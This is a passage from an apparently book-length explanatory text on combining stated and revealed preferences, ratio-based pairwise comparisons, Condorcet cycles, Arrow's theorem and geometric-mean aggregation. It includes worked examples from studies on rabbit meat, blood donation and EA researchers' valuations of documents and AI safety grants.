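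Helveston and colleagues found that the test can also wrongly reject shared utilities when the real choices come from too few distinct sets of options. Car buyers in a given year all choose from nearly the same models, so thousands of purchases may contain effectively only one set. Helveston and colleagues also reviewed 29 studies that pooled the two kinds of data, and only one had considered whether missing attributes distorted the real choices.

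A newer method doesn't require shared utilities at all. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use survey answers to identify similar people, then compare what those people actually do. Suppose we want to know whether poor health makes people stop working, and we asked 100 people about their plans two years earlier:

| | Stopped, in good health | Stopped, in poor health |
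|---|---|---|
| **Had expected to keep working** | 4 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| **Had expected to stop** | 5 of 10 | 24 of 40 |
| **Everyone** | 9 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Overall, people in poor health were 34 percentage points more likely to stop working. Among people with the same expectations, the difference was only 10 points. Most of the overall gap arose because people who had expected to stop were also more likely to be in poor health. The stated expectations don't have to be accurate for this comparison to be valid, but they do have to capture whatever traits affect both health and work.

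Méango and colleagues applied the method to an American survey in which people under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from actual choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to it. In this case, hypothetical bias seems to have mattered more than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

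When the survey answers and the real choices come from different people, as they often do, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. In one simulation, real choices alone narrowed a probability only to between 0.29 and 0.79. Adding survey answers from other people, along with everyone's gender, narrowed the range to between 0.41 and 0.74, and further assumptions narrowed it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

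### A ratio matrix against a choice experiment

Two stated methods can also give conflicting results. Kallas, Lambarraa and Gil, in *Analytical Hierarchy Process Versus the Choice Experiments*, interviewed 50 restaurant owners, mainly in the province of Barcelona, about rabbit meat. In a choice experiment, each owner made nine choices, each time picking one of two products or neither. The owners also made ratio judgments on Saaty's scale about the importance of origin, format and brand, and about the options within each. The pairwise comparison matrices left out price.

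The researchers multiplied each option's weight by the weight of its attribute, then ranked the results alongside the money values from the choice experiment:

| | Weight from ratio matrices | Rank | Value in choices, per kg | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole rabbit** | 0.238 | 1 | €0.24 | 2 |
| **From Catalonia** | 0.190 | 2 | €0.70 | 1 |
| **In pieces** | 0.168 | 3 | €0.11 | 3 |
| **Quality brand** | 0.107 | 4 | €0.09 | 4 |
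| **Boneless** | 0.084 | 5 | −€0.35 | 8 |
| **From elsewhere in Spain** | 0.083 | 6 | −€0.06 | 6 |
| **Commercial brand** | 0.046 | 7 | −€0.09 | 7 |
| **Unbranded** | 0.043 | 8 | €0.00 | 5 |
| **Foreign** | 0.040 | 9 | −€0.64 | 9 |

Five of the nine options have the same rank in both lists, while two random orders would match on one on average. But four of those five have money values that were indistinguishable from zero in the experiment, so some of the exact matches may be luck.

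The methods agree better within each attribute. Both rank Catalonia first, the rest of Spain second and foreign meat last, and both rank whole rabbit first, pieces second and boneless meat last. They differ only on whether a commercial brand is better than no brand, and those two options were nearly tied in both methods.

The largest differences in rank, for boneless and unbranded meat, arise partly because the two methods calculate values differently. The ratio matrices gave format almost half the total weight, and even the worst format received a share of it. In the choice experiment, by contrast, the worst option of an important attribute gets a large negative value. We therefore learn little about the owners' preferences by comparing boneless meat with unbranded meat across the two lists.

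The disagreement about which attribute matters most is harder to explain. Format had a weight of 0.49 in the matrices and origin 0.31. In the choices, moving from the worst origin to the best was worth €1.33 per kilogram, compared with €0.59 for format. The owners may have judged the importance of "origin" without thinking of the particular countries, or answered differently once price was involved. Kallas and colleagues did not compare either method with what the owners bought, so the study can't show which was closer to their real choices.

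### Which source to trust

If stated and revealed comparisons still conflict after an analyst has checked that they concern the same options, their average may not be useful. The analyst can trust what people do, trust what they say on reflection, or keep a separate utility function for each source.

Forecasters should usually trust behaviour, because they need to predict the effects of habits and obstacles as well as preferences. *Stated versus revealed preferences* (De Corte et al., 2021) compared how often blood donors said they would give blood with how often they did. In a pilot survey, intended frequency exceeded actual frequency by 41% for men and 30% for women. A revised survey reduced the gaps to 34% and 16%. Blood services sometimes turn donors away temporarily, which explained 29% of the remaining gap for men and 86% for women. To predict how much blood it will collect, a service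 should rely on actual donations, whatever the reason for the gap.

The same study shows why behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. If the service turned a woman away, her not giving blood does not show that she was unwilling. Choices also depend on what is on offer, as Hawkins argues about housing. For giving advice, asking people to reflect is therefore more useful than looking at their past behaviour. If a smoker asks for help deciding whether to quit, telling her that she has revealed a preference for cigarettes does not help. An adviser can explain the options, ask what she wants and check whether she still wants it after she has considered the drawbacks. But she may say what sounds admirable, or give an answer that depends on the wording of the question.

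Keeping separate utility functions for revealed and stated preferences is most useful for judging policies, because predicting what people will do is a different task from deciding whether it is good for them. Suppose cigarettes cost €10 a packet, and a smoker's purchases imply that she values a packet at €12. On reflection, she says it is worth only €5 because of the harm to her health. Averaging the two values gives €8.50, which wrongly predicts that she doesn't buy cigarettes. The value of €12 explains why she buys them now, and predicts that she will stop if a tax raises the price to €13.

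Whether the tax helps her depends on which value we use. She used to pay €10 a packet, so for each one she no longer buys, she loses €2 if it is really worth €12 to her and gains €5 if it is worth €5. Keeping both values shows the disagreement, but it also lets an analyst pick whichever supports a favoured policy. The case for using her reflective value is much stronger if she has tried to quit, or gives the same answer when asked again in a different way.

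## Combining the comparisons of several people

A cigarette tax affects many smokers, who may not all want the same thing, so an analyst judging the tax has to combine their preferences. The simplest way is to let the majority decide each comparison, but this can produce a cycle even if nobody has circular preferences.

### Condorcet's three voters

The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose three friends rank three cities for a holiday:

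| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| **Ben** | Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| **Cara** | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Bangkok |

Each friend's preferences are transitive. The matrix below counts how many of them prefer the row city to the column city:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | – | 2 | 1 |
| **Bangkok** | 1 | – | 2 |
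| **Cardiff** | 2 | 1 | – |

The majority prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. Whichever city the friends choose, two of them would rather go to one of the others.

We can't tell from this matrix whether each friend is consistent. Three people with circular preferences could produce the same counts if two of them shared the majority's cycle and the third had the reverse one. Saari (2021) traces many problems with pairwise methods to splitting the comparison into pairs, because sensible answers for each pair may not combine into a sensible overall answer.

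Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the share that produces cycles rises with the number of people and options, so cycles would be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings were equally likely. Even small departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

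Cycles also disappear if people disagree along a single dimension. Suppose the friends cared only about temperature, and each liked a city less the further its temperature was from their ideal. The city with the middle temperature would then be nobody's last choice. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle. Condorcet's example doesn't fit this pattern, because each city is someone's last choice.

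### What Arrow's theorem adds

We might hope to avoid cycles by replacing majority voting with a better rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking, and set five conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
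- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are at least three options and two people. Majority voting fails only the second.

The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (not the property of that name in McFadden's model), is the most disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with the Borda count, which gives four points for a first place among four options, three for a second, and so on. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, A wins by 10 points to 9, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

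The same thing can happen when we fit utilities to a group's choices. An option's Borda score is its total number of pairwise wins plus a constant, and the Bradley–Terry model also ranks options by total wins when every pair has been compared equally often.

Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs, because he thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. Ratio judgments contain more information than rankings. Suppose Ann and Ben each think Amsterdam is 1.5 times as good as Bangkok, while Cara thinks Bangkok is 4 times as good as Amsterdam. Multiplying the ratios of Amsterdam to Bangkok gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.56, which favours Bangkok. If Cara had said 2 instead of 4, the product would have been 1.13, which favours Amsterdam.

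None of the friends would have changed their order, so this rule breaks Arrow's fourth condition. It satisfies a weaker version, in which the group's order of two options depends only on each person's ratio between them. If the individual judgments are consistent, the rule also satisfies the other four conditions. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because ratio judgments take strength of preference into account.

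Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we know the strength of each person's preferences on an interval scale but can't compare one person's scale with another's. A ratio scale helps because it also has a zero. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, show that if all utilities are positive, the continuous rules that respect unanimous preferences rank options by a weighted geometric mean of those utilities.

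This makes the doubt about whether preferences have a zero more serious. The traveller called Bangkok twice as good as Amsterdam when she counted from staying at home, and three times as good when she counted from a dull holiday. Suppose a friend thinks Amsterdam is 2.5 times as good as Bangkok. The geometric mean of their ratios favours Amsterdam if the traveller counts from staying at home and Bangkok if she counts from the dull holiday, although her preferences are the same in both cases.

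The result also changes if some options can have negative utility. Weymark and Tsui show that every continuous rule that respects unanimity then makes one person a dictator. The philosopher Jacob Nebel notes that this result needs a weaker assumption than the familiar dictatorship result for rankings and interval scales.

### Why the geometric mean

Suppose one person thinks Cardiff is 4 times as good as Bangkok, and another thinks it is 1/4 as good. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125. If we instead ask how many times as good Bangkok is, the answers are 1/4 and 4, and their mean is again 2.125, so each city would be about twice as good as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, so the opposite judgments cancel out.

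Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cite a 1983 proof by János Aczél and Thomas Saaty that singles out the geometric mean. It uses three conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone gives the same judgment, the group's judgment is the same.
- **Homogeneity:** if everyone judges one ratio to be t times as large as another, so does the group.
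- **Reciprocity:** reversing the question turns the group's answer into its reciprocal.

The arithmetic mean satisfies the first two but not the third. The proof also needs the technical condition that each judgment contributes separately to the result. Without this condition, the median of three judgments would also qualify.

If every person's matrix is consistent, the matrix of geometric means is also consistent. Suppose Condorcet's three friends each think their first choice is twice as good as their second, and their second twice as good as their third. Each city then gets weights of 4, 2 and 1 from the three friends, so the three cities tie instead of forming a cycle.

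However, people who use larger numbers have more influence. If Ann squared all her ratios, she would count as much as two people who gave her original answers. That is reasonable if she really cares more, but not if she uses bigger numbers than her friends out of habit or exaggerates to get her way.

### Averaging judgments or finished weights

An analyst can average people's judgments and then calculate the group's weights, or calculate each person's weights and then average those. Both methods give the same result if each person fills in a single complete matrix and every step uses the geometric mean. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) proves that the row geometric mean is the only ranking method that meets three conditions: the items' labels don't affect the ranking, more favorable judgments of an item help it, and combining judgments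 never reverses the order of two items when everyone's individual results agree on that order.

In the AHP the order can matter, because the method adds scores across criteria. Forman and Peniwati construct an example with three people, two options and three equally important criteria. If we take the options to be holidays, the table shows how many times as good A is as B:

| | Food | Beach | Price | Score of A | Score of B |
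|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| **Ben** | 1/2 | 99 | 1/9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| **Cara** | 99 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| **Pooled judgments** | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1/9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Everyone prefers B, but pooling their judgments puts A first. Each 99 has a large effect on the geometric mean, but it can raise one person's score for A on that criterion only from 0.9, which a ratio of 9 would give, to 0.99. Averaging the finished scores instead gives B 0.60 and A 0.40. (Forman and Peniwati deliberately went beyond Saaty's limit of 9 to make the effect clear.)

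Forman and Peniwati (1998) recommend averaging each person's final weights when people have their own values, and pooling their judgments before computing weights when the members of a group have agreed to act as one. In the second case, they consider it irrelevant whether the result contradicts a preference that every member shares. That goes too far if the judgments are about taste, since the pooled result can then favor an option that nobody in the group wants.

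Combining several people's comparisons is more defensible when the judgments are about facts, because people can agree on a preference for incompatible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

### Six researchers and fifteen documents

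Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried ratio judgments on a much harder question. He asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, to judge the value of 15 documents. These ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task.

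Sempere had built an app that showed two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. As Sempere explains in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, the app chose the pairs by merge sort. This procedure sorts small groups of items and then merges them two at a time, repeatedly comparing the first remaining item in each. It skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers, so it needs far fewer than the 105 possible comparisons. It also gives people no chance to produce a cycle, so the absence of cycles is not evidence that their preferences were transitive.

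The sizes of the judgments could still conflict. If someone says that A is twice as valuable as B and 100 times as valuable as C, the app can still ask her to compare B and C, because ranking A above both doesn't settle their order. Her answer may conflict with the first two, which imply that B is 50 times as valuable as C.

A researcher's comparisons often conflicted with each other. For example, Misha Yagudin valued one document at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. The first should therefore have been worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but he put it at 33 times when he compared the two directly.

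To combine such answers, Sempere set the value of one document to 1 and looked for chains of comparisons that led to it, each going only up or only down in value. If three chains implied that a document was worth 60, 20 and 25, he took the geometric mean, which is about 31.

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much the documents differed in value. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated the best document about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. When Sempere combined the values geometrically, Leech's wider range gave his answers more influence.

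In the comments on Sempere's study, Leech defended such large gaps. He estimated that an encyclopedia stub had 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, concerned a problem over 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new ideas. Multiplying these gives a gap of 11 orders of magnitude. Another participant, Linch Zhang, commented that he had very little intuition about the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply.

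### The reanalysis by regression

In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) fitted each researcher's values by least squares on the logarithms of their judgments. This method uses every judgment, including those that Sempere's chains leave out. It reduced the range of Leech's values from 12.6 orders of magnitude to about 9, so part of the reported disagreement depended on the method.

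Moss measured agreement among the six with a coefficient that equals 1 when everyone gives the same values. It came to 0.70, which impressed him. Leech and Yagudin agreed most closely, at 0.91, while Leech and Moorhouse agreed least, at 0.40.

This is compatible with the large disagreements that worried Sempere. The coefficient measures the differences between people relative to the differences between documents, on a logarithmic scale. The list included both a forum comment and Shannon's paper, so two people could disagree by a factor of 100 about many documents and the coefficient could still be high. If all 15 documents had been of similar quality, the same disagreements would have produced a much lower coefficient.

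Moss also estimated the typical size of each person's errors:

| | Error in the logarithm | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| **Jaime Sevilla** | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| **Linch Zhang** | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| **Misha Yagudin** | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| **Ozzie Gooen** | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| **Fin Moorhouse** | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| **Gavin Leech** | 2.22 | 9.2 |

Yagudin's conflict between 400 and 33, a factor of 12, is therefore unremarkable. It involved four judgments, and four independent errors of his usual size would typically produce a mismatch by a factor of about 6.

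Leech had by far the largest errors, although Sempere had called him "generally consistent" because Leech had paid particular attention to consistency. Sempere was describing the overall pattern of Leech's answers, while Moss's measure squares the errors, so a few very large ones can dominate it. Sempere had noticed one such error, in a pair for which Leech's answers implied a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. When Moss removed four of Leech's answers, Leech's error fell to 0.87, similar to the others'.

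That supports Sempere's view that most of Leech's answers were consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that Leech was more consistent than the others. Removing anyone's four worst answers would reduce their error, but Moss did this only for Leech.

### Should people try to be consistent?

Moss advises people against calculating their answers to match earlier ones, because the result then depends on the order of the questions. He thinks they should judge each pair separately, with any contradictions handled statistically.

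Suppose A is twice as good as B, and B is twice as good as C. Someone mistakenly says that A is 8 times as good as B, but correctly says that B is twice as good as C. If she calculates the ratio of A to C from these two answers, she will get 16, and her matrix will be consistent but still contain the mistake. If she instead compares A and C directly and correctly says 4, least squares will reduce her ratio of A to B from 8 to about 5.

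For the same reason, Moss sees no statistical need to prevent cycles, and he would allow researchers to ask a question more than once. By contrast, *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (2025) proposes collecting only one comparison fewer than the number of items, such as 14 for 15 documents, and calculating the rest, which guarantees a consistent matrix. This saves a good deal of effort, but no answer can then correct or contradict another.

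Moss's advice concerns people's first answers, so it does not rule out showing them their largest contradictions afterwards. Doing so might have revealed whether Leech's four unusual answers were slips.

### What six people can show

The study shows that thoughtful people can give ratio judgments that differ by large factors, and that their rankings can agree much more closely than their ratios. It can't show how common this is, because Sempere chose six people whose judgment he respected. Some of them were also unsure what "value" meant. It could include everything a document led to, or only what would not have happened without it, and people who used different meanings would disagree even if they made no errors.

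There was also no right answer to check against, unlike in Saaty's tests of distance and brightness. Combining several people's judgments reduces independent errors. Condorcet proved a version of this for juries. If three jurors are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one juror. The six researchers belonged to the same movement, so they may have shared some errors, which can't be detected from an agreement score of 0.70.

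Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried to improve the method. Six researchers, four of them from the first study, valued nine research grants. Most used two methods. One was the app, which now accepted ranges instead of single numbers. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with something larger. A researcher's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap.

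After an hour's discussion, the ranges from different people mostly overlapped. Sempere considers this weak evidence of accuracy, because people may have shared useful knowledge or given in to social pressure. Wide ranges also overlap easily, and one person's range for a grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000.

Some researchers also thought that certain grants might have done harm. This was a problem because the geometric mean doesn't work for a mix of positive and negative values. For important decisions, Sempere now recommends estimating each step by which a grant might have an effect, although he still finds quick ratio judgments useful for smaller ones.

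### Tables of value ratios

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), where Sempere did this work, later proposed storing estimates as ratios, as well as asking for them in that form. Each entry in its tables is a range of possible ratios between two items, with a probability for each ratio. A person writes a short computer program that describes how the items are related and calculates all the ratios.

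The main advantage of the table is that it keeps track of uncertainties that items share. Suppose we think $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and $5 between 0.005 and 500. Most of this uncertainty is about how to convert money into health, and it affects both sums equally. If we treated the two ranges as unrelated, we would wrongly conclude that $1 had about a one in three chance of being worth more than $5. A table of ratios can record both that $5 is worth nearly 5 times as much as $1 and that the value of either in minutes of healthy life is very uncertain.

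These tables can't reveal contradictions the way a person's own matrix can. If the program calculates every ratio from the same set of possible values, the ratios will always be consistent, even if the values are badly wrong.

Negative values remain a problem. If one person values two projects at 4 and 2, and another values them at −4 and −2, both will report a ratio of 2, even though one would fund the projects and the other would stop them. QURI therefore suggests storing the two values together instead of their ratio. That preserves the signs, but the two people still have to agree on which projects are better than nothing.
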